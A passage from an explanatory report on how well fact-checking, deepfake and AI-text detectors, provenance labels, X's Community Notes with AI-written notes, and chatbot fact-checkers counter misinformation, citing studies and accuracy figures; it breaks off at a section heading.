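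This is a large effect for such a simple measure. But the experimenters labelled a high proportion of the false headlines, while on a real platform most false posts have no label because nobody has checked them. Claim matching can narrow the gap. Once a fact-checker has written an article about a false claim, software can find thousands of posts that repeat it, and the platform can label them all. This requires a platform that is willing to show the labels and someone to pay for the original article.

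### The money runs out

Both of those conditions have become harder to meet since January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. It has kept the programme in other countries, and it paid Full Fact £353,475 in 2024. Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, told Tobitt that labels on Facebook and Instagram were an "absolute godsend" because they reached people who would never visit a fact-checking site.

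Google stopped displaying ClaimReview information in its search results in June 2025. Until then, someone who searched for a disputed claim might see a summary of the claim and the fact-checker's conclusion beside the link. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) says that fact-checkers had tagged over 200,000 articles with ClaimReview. People in the EU saw fact-checks in Google's results more than 120 million times in six months of 2024. Nobody knows how many of them read or believed the conclusions, so the figure doesn't show how much the fact-checks helped. The tags still work, but fact-checkers now have less reason to add them, and tools like Squash can't find untagged articles as easily.

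Google was the first to fund Full Fact's automated fact-checking, which Babakar called "quite brave of them" in Google News Initiative's *TrustServista*. Full Fact (2025) announced in October that this support had ended. In 2024 the charity had received over £1 million from Google or funds it supports, including £443,482 for its AI software, out of a total income of £2.9 million. Full Fact blamed the technology companies' wish to please the Trump administration. The charity's interpretation may well be right, but it had earlier admitted that it didn't know why Google had dropped the ClaimReview display.

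Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, at the end of 2025. It owns and is still developing its AI tools, which it says let small teams "work at internet scale" (Full Fact, 2026). But Frankel thought the charity was probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year earlier. Losing a funder had reduced its output even though its software still worked.

Fact-checkers elsewhere have similar problems. In an International Fact-Checking Network survey of more than 100 of them, three-quarters reported being financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in 2025. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count, lists 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 closed. The total is still more than twice the figure at the end of 2016, when there were about 180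 projects.

The total also doesn't show that some projects matter more than others. The Washington Post abandoned its Fact Checker column in 2025, after almost 20 years, when its long-time author Glenn Kessler took a buyout. The column was one of the three main sources of fact-checks that Squash had used for debates and conventions. Tools that depend on claim matching can still match old claims to its old articles, but they will have fewer new fact-checks to work with.

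## Software that detects deepfakes and AI-written text

Fact-checking is slow because someone has to establish what is true. Detectors only check whether AI made or altered an image, recording or text, which they can do in seconds. If they were reliable, platforms could label deepfakes (realistic AI-made media that often show people doing or saying things they never did), and users could tell which pictures to trust.

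In September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft and several universities announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with $1 million in prizes. In *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), Meta said it hoped such work would help people "better assess the legitimacy of content they see online". This aim was modest and had no date attached, but companies that sell detectors have promised more. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, found several that claimed over 98% or 99% accuracy.

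### Learning the traces of known generators

Most detectors are classifiers that have learnt statistical differences between genuine and AI-made items. For example, some image generators build a picture by enlarging a much smaller one, which leaves faint patterns in the pixels. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) cites early work in which a classifier trained on one generator also recognised images from similar generators, because those generators left the same patterns.

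A new generator may leave different traces. Platforms also shrink and compress uploaded files, which can destroy the fine detail that contains the traces. Small edits are hard to detect too, because most of the pixels still come from a genuine photograph. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph that someone submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. Two parked vehicles had been edited out, and the rest of the scene was real.

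Detectors sometimes learn incidental differences between real and fake examples. If the fakes in the training data were compressed differently from the genuine photographs, a detector may learn to recognise the compression. For text, *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites collections of scientific writing in which line breaks alone were enough to distinguish the human texts from the AI texts. A detector that relied on line breaks would do very well on those collections but badly almost anywhere else.

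### The 2020 contest and its hidden test

The contest's training data was about 119,000 ten-second clips, most of them fakes that Facebook had made by swapping the faces of paid actors. Entrants could test their models on 4,000 similar clips and see their rank on a public leaderboard (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*). Facebook chose the winners using 10,000 clips that entrants never saw. Half of those came from the internet, and the rest showed new actors, some with distortions such as a dog-face filter added. Half the clips in each test were fake, so guessing would score about 50%.

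The best model on the public test was 82.56% accurate. Selim Seferbekov's winning model was 65.18% accurate on the hidden test. It had ranked fourth on the public test, so its accuracy probably fell by slightly less than the 17 points between those figures. Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told reporters that "the winning models were 82% accuracy", according to VentureBeat. The model with that score hadn't finished in the top five.

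The models had the most difficulty with the internet clips, on which the best had an AUC of 0.734. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Seferbekov's model was still useful with a strict threshold. When it was set to catch only a tenth of the internet fakes, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. That share fell to 54% when the threshold was loosened to catch nine-tenths of them.

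An investigator could therefore have used such a model to find a few likely fakes, but a platform couldn't have let it label videos automatically. Dolhansky and colleagues also warned that in practice fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake, in which case nearly all the flags would be false alarms. Facebook called detection "very much an unsolved problem", but Biometric Update's *Deepfake challenge results show industry leaders are ready to protect public* reports that executives at ID R&D, the company that finished eighth, thought the best systems were already useful. Those systems would have missed over 40% of the fakes in the hidden test.

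### Fakes that people had really shared

A better test came from TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit whose website let journalists, and later anyone, check suspicious media. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

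Open-source detectors that had been nearly perfect on older tests did far worse on a newer one. Their AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, leaving most close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. The best commercial products did much better, with accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Chandra and colleagues estimated that human forensic analysts would reach at least 90%.

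This test was harder than everyday use in one respect, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. But the audio result may overstate how well detectors work, because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Retraining the open-source detectors on part of the new collection raised the accuracy of the best audio model to 86% and the best video model to 75%, close to the commercial products. Much of the problem was therefore old training data, which developers can fix by updating it regularly. Other weaknesses were harder to remove. Adding background music, a common trick, made even the retrained audio detectors miss many more fakes.

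### Text detectors recover from a bad start

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI published a free classifier for detecting AI-written text. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that it caught only 26% of the AI-written passages in a test and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if a tenth of a school's essays were AI-written, about three-quarters of the essays it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI told people not to rely on it as their main evidence, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy". The product failed, but OpenAI hadn't promised much, and had said it was unclear whether detection would have the advantage in the long run.

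Within about two years, however, software could detect AI text. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago study, Jabarian and Imas (2025) took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four recent LLMs write passages to match. The table shows the error rates when a score of 0.5 or more counted as AI. The ranges cover the four LLMs.

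| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa (free, trained on GPT-2 text) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The choice of detector matters a great deal. The free detector caught nearly all the AI passages, but only because it labeled nearly every passage as AI-written.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested detectors on text from newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and each of the three commercial detectors missed at most two of 297 passages the models wrote from a simple prompt. When Epoch AI gave the models five samples of an author's work and asked them to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10–18% of the passages. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter.

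False alarms seem to be rare outside such tests too. Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran GPTZero on the essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026). It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before people could have used ChatGPT. In the 2025 cycle it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme had banned AI. Isley and colleagues also found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often, a fault earlier research had found in such tools.

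Deliberate evasion is a more serious weakness. Jabarian and Imas put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to escape detection. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used another humanizer, Undetectable AI, and Pangram's average score for the rewritten text fell to 0.03–0.04. The better detectors can now provide good evidence that AI wrote a text, but only weak evidence that a person did.

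It also isn't always clear which text a detector should flag. *Humanized but Still True?* cites a test in which two open detectors caught 91–94% of text written directly by an LLM, but only 15–31% of human text that an LLM had rewritten. A teacher who allows help with grammar may not want the rewritten text flagged.

### Images, audio and video in 2025 and 2026

Detectors for other media have improved less evenly. In September 2025, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University tested commercial tools on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 94% for the nine image tools and from 45% to 77% for the three video tools. Most of the videos were fake, so a program that labeled every video fake would have been about 82% accurate, more accurate than any of the three video tools.

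The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The best audio detectors did well even with heavily altered recordings, and the tools were generally better at recognising real images than fake ones. Most of the tools missed AI edits to real photographs. The White House posted an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, and most of the detectors classified it as real.

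False alarms on real photographs can also do harm, especially in a war. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. On 15 authentic photographs related to the US–Iran war, 13% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. Hive and Sightengine made no such mistakes, but they were the worst at spotting photographs that NewsGuard had edited to change their meaning. Sightengine caught only five of 15. These samples are small, but the results are consistent with some tools needing more evidence than others before they flag an image.

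Yu and colleagues published the hardest of the recent tests in October 2026. They gathered 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised image detectors, mostly from academic research, caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One detector had averaged 95% on eight older tests, with real and fake images weighted equally, but scored 61% on this one.

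General-purpose AI models did better, though they weren't built to detect fakes. The best, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the real photographs. Such models can use general knowledge as well as the image itself. One model classified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because the sign had survived that fire. Captions and watermarks in the surrounding post also helped. On the 126 images that Yu and colleagues could crop out of a post, cropping reduced Gemini's recall from 78% to 60%.

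That result is promising, because knowledge of events doesn't go out of date when someone releases a new image generator. But such knowledge may help least with breaking news, when the model has little information about what happened. The test also left out the specialised commercial detectors that had performed best on Lin and colleagues' images.

### Provenance records and watermarks

The main alternative to detection is to mark media when they are made. A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file that describes how it was made and edited. The usual standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image or sound. Software can strip a provenance record from a file, and a watermark helps only if the generator added one and the checker can read it. Google's SynthID detector, for example, works only on items made with Google's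 AI, and the broadcasters' association EBU reports that people have built tools they say can remove the mark.

Combining the methods helps. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young 2026), a Microsoft report, covers provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints (which match a file against known copies). According to The Decoder, the researchers modelled 60 combinations of these methods under realistic attacks, and only 20 gave high confidence. Those 20 required either an intact provenance record that matched the file or a watermark that led to such a record.

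Users benefit only if platforms display this information, and often they don't. For an October 2025 audit, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

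The system can work, at least for unaltered files. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the content from OpenAI's models in the March audit. The failures therefore seem to depend more on companies' choices and cooperation than on technical limits.

Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the EU have required makers of generative AI to offer the public a detector for their own output. When Indicator checked 13 companies that month, seven appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

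### What a label changes

People may still believe the wrong thing about a correctly labelled item. Fact-checkers' warnings reduce belief in false headlines, but those warnings mark a claim as false, whereas an "AI-generated" label only describes how an item was made. An AI-made illustration can accompany a true story, for example. The system may also miss some fakes, and Lin and colleagues worry that labels on the others will falsely reassure people about everything unlabelled.

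Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to rate essays and guess which were AI-written. The officers' ratings were lower for essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing. This shows that suspicion affects how people judge quality, which is different from whether they believe a claim.

A detector's result can also spread a false belief. In 2026 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Hive rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background. Social media users then cited the rating as proof that Netanyahu was dead. The video was authentic, though the software may have correctly detected some editing.

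Detectors do not help against misinformation that involves no AI. A genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story, and a perfect detector would correctly classify it as real. If, hypothetically, 5% of the false posts about an election contained AI-made media, labelling all of that media correctly would not affect the other 95%.

The share of false election posts made with AI is hard to infer from collections of deepfakes. Most of the fakes that Lin and colleagues studied date from 2023 and 2024, and they link this timing to the US presidential election and the spread of generative AI. But their database lists only deepfake incidents, so it leaves out most of the false statements and misleading captions that people wrote without AI. Yu and colleagues' 2026 collection doesn't show the share either, because they chose how many fake and genuine images to include. Measuring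 it would require a representative sample of false election posts, including those without pictures.

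## Community Notes and notes drafted by AI

People can correct things that a deepfake detector can't, such as a false caption on a genuine photograph. X (formerly Twitter) shows some of these corrections under posts through Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm selects which ones everybody sees. Meta has copied the system, Forethought has proposed extending it to the whole internet, and AI has written a growing share of the notes on X since September 2025.

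### How the algorithm chooses a note

Birdwatch at first showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under that rule, a large group of like-minded volunteers could push through any note that suited them. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described Twitter's replacement, a bridging algorithm, which rewards notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. It predicts how each person will rate each note, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

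predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings alone. It assigns similar numbers to people who tend to like the same notes, and numbers with opposite signs to people who tend to disagree. In practice, these numbers match political leanings fairly closely. The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. A note can appear if its helpfulness term is at least 0.40.

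Suppose the overall average is 0.3, every rater is equally lenient (so that term is zero), and raters' viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Note A gets 100 ratings. All 90 raters on the +1 side call it helpful, and all 10 on the −1 side call it unhelpful. To reproduce these ratings, the algorithm needs:

0.3 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 1

0.3 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0

The solution gives Note A a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.2, so it fails even though 90% of its raters liked it. Note B gets 50 ratings from each side, and 40 of each 50 are favourable. Its average is 0.8 on both sides, so its viewpoint is 0, its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and it passes with 80% approval. The old 84% rule would have shown Note A and hidden Note B.

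The real algorithm also holds back notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) calculates that the algorithm treats each note as if it started with about nine extra ratings that gave it no credit. With 100 ratings, Note B's helpfulness shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.46, and the note still passes. With 20 equally good ratings, it would shrink to 0.34, and the note would need more ratings to pass.

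Agreement between opponents is a proxy for accuracy. It works well if the two sides have different prejudices, because a biased note will then usually annoy one of them. If both sides share a false belief, a note that repeats it can pass.

### What a note changes

When X launched the programme, it promised to "broaden the range of voices" fighting misinformation, according to Indicator. That promise is too vague to score, but Wojcik and colleagues set a more testable goal of finding notes that people of different politics considered helpful and that made readers less likely to agree with misleading claims.

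Researchers tested the notes on Twitter users who weren't in the pilot, showing some a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. In the April 2022 survey, notes chosen by the bridging algorithm made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier wave, the algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Twitter then randomly showed or hid notes during normal use, and people who could see them were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

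However, the notes had no significant effect when the survey asked people to rate how accurate the post was, instead of asking whether they agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted that the claim was wrong but still felt the post expressed a larger truth.

All of them worked for Twitter, but later outside studies found effects at least as large. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who also work on the system at X, summarise several of these studies in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced spread by an average of 62% and raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103%. Odds aren't the same as probability, so if 10% of authors would have deleted a post anyway, a note would raise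 that to about 18%.

The notes that appear also seem to be accurate. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. That is an impressive result for volunteers, though it covers only one subject, which has plenty of authoritative sources.

### Notes that arrive late or never

X published only 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings, according to a study cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion that relies largely on research about X. Another study found that for 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note proposed, X never showed the note.

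The system therefore seems to have high precision and low recall. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one. But a bad note does less harm than a wrongful deletion, since readers can still see the post and judge for themselves. X probably doesn't need to be as cautious as a platform that deletes posts.

Laprevotte tested a less cautious rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule publishes a note if its ratings are stronger, on every measure the rule tracks, than those of several notes that X has already published. It would have shown 35,945 extra notes, and raters from the general population liked these about as much as the notes that only X's algorithm published. It would also have missed about a quarter of the notes that X published.

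Notes also arrive late. A typical note has appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. The study of notes up to January 2025 found an average delay of 26 hours, and another study cited by the Oversight Board found 65.7 hours. Professional fact-checkers can be slower still. According to research that Laprevotte cites, their typical article during the 2022 US midterms came out four days after a false story first appeared.

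This timing greatly reduces the benefit. Suppose a misleading post would eventually get 1,000 reposts, and a note appears after 800. If the note cuts the remaining reposts by 46%, the post gets 908 reposts, a reduction of about 9%. Most misleading posts never get a note, so the effect on misinformation as a whole must be smaller. This helps explain why a study of the programme's gradual roll-out, also cited by Laprevotte, found only limited reductions in total engagement with misinformation.

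The delay matters most in emergencies. During the 2024 British riots after the Southport stabbings, five prominent accounts that had spread false information posted 1,060 times and received over 430 million views. Only one of those posts got a note. X may be able to reach some people afterwards. Elon Musk, its owner, said in July 2026 that the company would message users about posts that receive a note (Campbell (2026), in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*).

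Volunteers also depend on professional fact-checkers. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that notes about already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. The recent closures and job cuts suggest there will be fewer fact-checks, which would leave volunteers with less to cite.

### AI joins as a writer

Community Notes was short of timely notes, so X's team and several academics proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) that both people and AI write notes, but only people rate them. X announced a pilot in July 2025. According to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, X said AI writers would help people, not replace them, and that the arrangement would in time provide "increasingly accurate, less biased, and broadly helpful information".

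According to Miller and colleagues, a new AI writer must submit 50 test notes before it can publish notes for rating. At least 95% of the test notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier that checks for abuse. A second model, trained on past notes and ratings, then predicts whether raters would find enough of them helpful. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

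Volunteers rate AI notes under the same rules as human ones, and a label shows that AI wrote them. An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total number of its notes, excluding those that hardly anyone rated. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An AI writer that submits many poor notes therefore soon loses most of its quota.

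AI's share of notes grew quickly. After the September 2025 launch, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street of the seven months to March 2026, put AI's share at 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those shown. It suggested that AI could be writing 10–20% of all notes by mid-2026, though it allowed for further growth. In June, a single AI system called the Community Writer wrote 41% of all notes and 52% of those shown.

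The Community Writer belongs to X. In May, Indicator wrote that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In October, the researcher Renée DiResta pointed out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the system.

### Whether AI notes are better

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran the most careful comparison. Their AI writer published 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.1 higher than human notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

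X nevertheless showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and had more time to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, 0.21 against 0.18.

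R Street found a much larger AI advantage, with X showing 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But the AI and human notes were on different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned. People can write about any post, including those that too few raters will see, so some of the AI advantage probably comes from the selection of posts.

AI notes were no faster than human notes at first. In R Street's data, the typical AI note took 6.0 hours to get a verdict and the typical human note took 6.3 hours, a difference that could be due to chance. X's Community Writer has since become faster by looking at posts earlier, before many users have flagged them. When it and someone else both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time.

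The most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. In Li and Bakker's study, raters gave this reason in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI often corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

All these results measure raters' opinions rather than accuracy. The study that judged 97% of notes accurate dates from 2024, before AI writers joined. Critical raters in Li and Bakker's study called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, which is mildly reassuring. But X trains its writer on what raters have previously found helpful, so it could learn to write notes that merely look convincing. X tries to prevent this with further AI checks, one of which compares a note's sources with the pictures in the post. An independent accuracy check of a random sample of AI notes would be a better test of X's promise of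 "increasingly accurate" information than raters' opinions are.

### Whether AI overwhelms or replaces people

All raters are volunteers, so a large number of AI notes could use up their time. So far, AI notes have needed fewer ratings than human ones. R Street counted 304 ratings for each AI note shown and 908 for each human one. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes shown with only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three.

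Collaborative Notes, a different use of AI that X introduced in February 2026, show what happens when few people rate a note. An LLM drafts each note and then revises it in response to volunteers' suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that the revisions made the notes more helpful, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The typical collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for the typical human note. Only 41% of the people who rated a first draft came back to rate the second. About 5% of the suggestions objected to using AI at all.

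AI hasn't replaced the raters, who still decide which notes appear. The evidence on whether it has replaced human writers is mixed. People wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026, while AI output rose from 93 notes a month to about 8,000. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had proposals only from AI, and 30% had proposals only from people. AI was therefore covering many posts for which people hadn't written notes, though some volunteers may have skipped a post because it already had an AI note.

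Human participation was also falling before AI writers arrived. Indicator reported in October 2025 that the number of monthly authors was between 30,000 and 40,000 throughout 2024 but had mostly declined in 2025. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes research in which submissions dropped substantially around the time X's chatbot Grok began answering users' questions in public. Some people may have asked Grok instead of writing a note, though other things may also have changed at the same time.

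The larger change is in who controls the writing. A system designed to operate without central control now gets about half its visible notes from the platform's owner. Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer's code is public, that it faces the same quotas as any other AI writer, and that raters can reject its notes. These safeguards help against false or partisan notes but are weaker against omissions, because raters can't approve a note that nobody has written. If X's software systematically ignored one kind of false claim, people would have to notice and write the missing notes themselves.

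### Meta's version

In January 2025, Meta announced that Community Notes would replace its American fact-checking programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built the system on X's published algorithm, and told the Oversight Board that requiring agreement across viewpoints "reduces the risk of bias". By September 2025, it was publishing about 6% of proposed notes.

Notes also have weaker consequences than the fact-checks they replaced. Meta used to show posts that fact-checkers had rated false to fewer people, but a note doesn't affect a post's distribution, though Meta notifies people who shared or commented on the post before its note appeared. Notes can also cover opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checkers couldn't label. Meta doesn't plan to let AI submit notes, but contributors may use AI to help write them.

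Meta asked the Board which countries it should leave out if it extended notes beyond the United States. The Board answered that notes could improve online discussion, but that delays and low publication rates raised "serious doubts" about whether they could meaningfully address harmful misinformation. It advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict. It also advised leaving out, at least at first, countries with repressive governments or a history of large disinformation networks, until Meta could show that its safeguards worked. In a repressive country, a volunteer whose identity leaked could be in danger. Organised groups could also manipulate the ratings. In one simulation of X's system, raters acting in bad faith could suppress notes they targeted when they made up 5–20% of all raters.

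The Board also worried about countries with several overlapping social divisions. The algorithm represents each rater's viewpoint with one number, which may capture a split between two large parties but miss a split over religion or caste. If supporters of both parties share a prejudice against a minority, the algorithm could treat their support for a note expressing it as agreement between opponents. South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence of this happening on X in India. Experts told the Board that an algorithm could take several divisions into account at once, so this weakness isn't inherent in the approach.

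The Board couldn't judge how well Meta's notes work in the United States because Meta gave it only a few summary figures, in confidence. The Board asked Meta to report every six months on how it was choosing countries. Meta agreed to this only in part in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, promising to consider the Board's criteria but naming no countries or dates.

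## Chatbots as fact-checkers for the public

Someone who doubts a post on X can now reply "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a volunteer to write a note. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, usually answers in public within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of about 1.6 million English-language fact-check requests sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service with its own account on X.

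The companies have promised accuracy only in broad terms. xAI says Grok is meant to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Google said its Gemini 2.5 models had "improved accuracy" because they reasoned before answering (quoted in Euronews, 2025). Musk also had Grok rewrite a million Wikipedia articles to "fix mistakes", and many of the new versions are labelled "Fact-checked by Grok". PolitiFact found that where these versions differed from Wikipedia, they were error-prone and poorly sourced.

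None of these promises came with an error rate or a date, so they are too vague to score as forecasts. But they encourage the testable belief that anyone can now become better informed by asking a chatbot whether something is true.

### How a chatbot reaches a verdict

A chatbot without web access answers from its training data. It may identify an old hoax, but it has no information about events after that data ends. Because it writes by producing likely text, it may also invent plausible details when it lacks information.

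A chatbot with web access turns a question into one or more searches, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. This helps with recent events, but the chatbot can now search badly, use a poor source or misread a good one.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much search helps. They asked 15 models, none newer than early 2025, to rate claims that PolitiFact had already rated on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models without search had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings, compared with at most 0.17 for random guessing. Search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it, and hardly ever cited a page.

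Choosing among six ratings is a strict test, because a model gets no credit for calling a "Mostly False" claim "False". An earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite found that an older model was nearly 70% accurate when it only had to choose between true and false.

The best models reached about 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so this result mainly shows that an LLM is good at claim matching, the step that Squash often got wrong. It is much weaker evidence of whether an LLM can check a claim that nobody has checked before.

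Even an answer with citations can mislead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Meta AI, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such story. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR also describes research on the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, in which the cited pages failed to support about one claim in nine. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a few were invented.

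Grok often doesn't give readers a source they can check. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### The experiment with ChatGPT 3.5

A chatbot's fact-checks can be accurate and still not help people. The best-known evidence comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in PNAS in 2024. They showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, and others saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or could click to see them. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half whether they would share it.

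| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

DeVerna and colleagues call the chatbot an accurate fact-checker for false content, which is fair, but it gave the right verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. A program that labeled every headline false would have got 20 right.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points among those who had to see them, a change small enough to be due to chance.

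ChatGPT labelled four true headlines as false, which reduced people's belief in them by about 13 points. It was unsure about two false headlines, and this raised belief in them by 9 points, though two headlines are very few to generalise from.

The true headlines that ChatGPT failed to confirm may have mattered more. Fact-checks by people helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines, by about 16 points, and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT was weakest at confirming true headlines, and confirmed only three.

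### Newer models help more, but people still follow their mistakes

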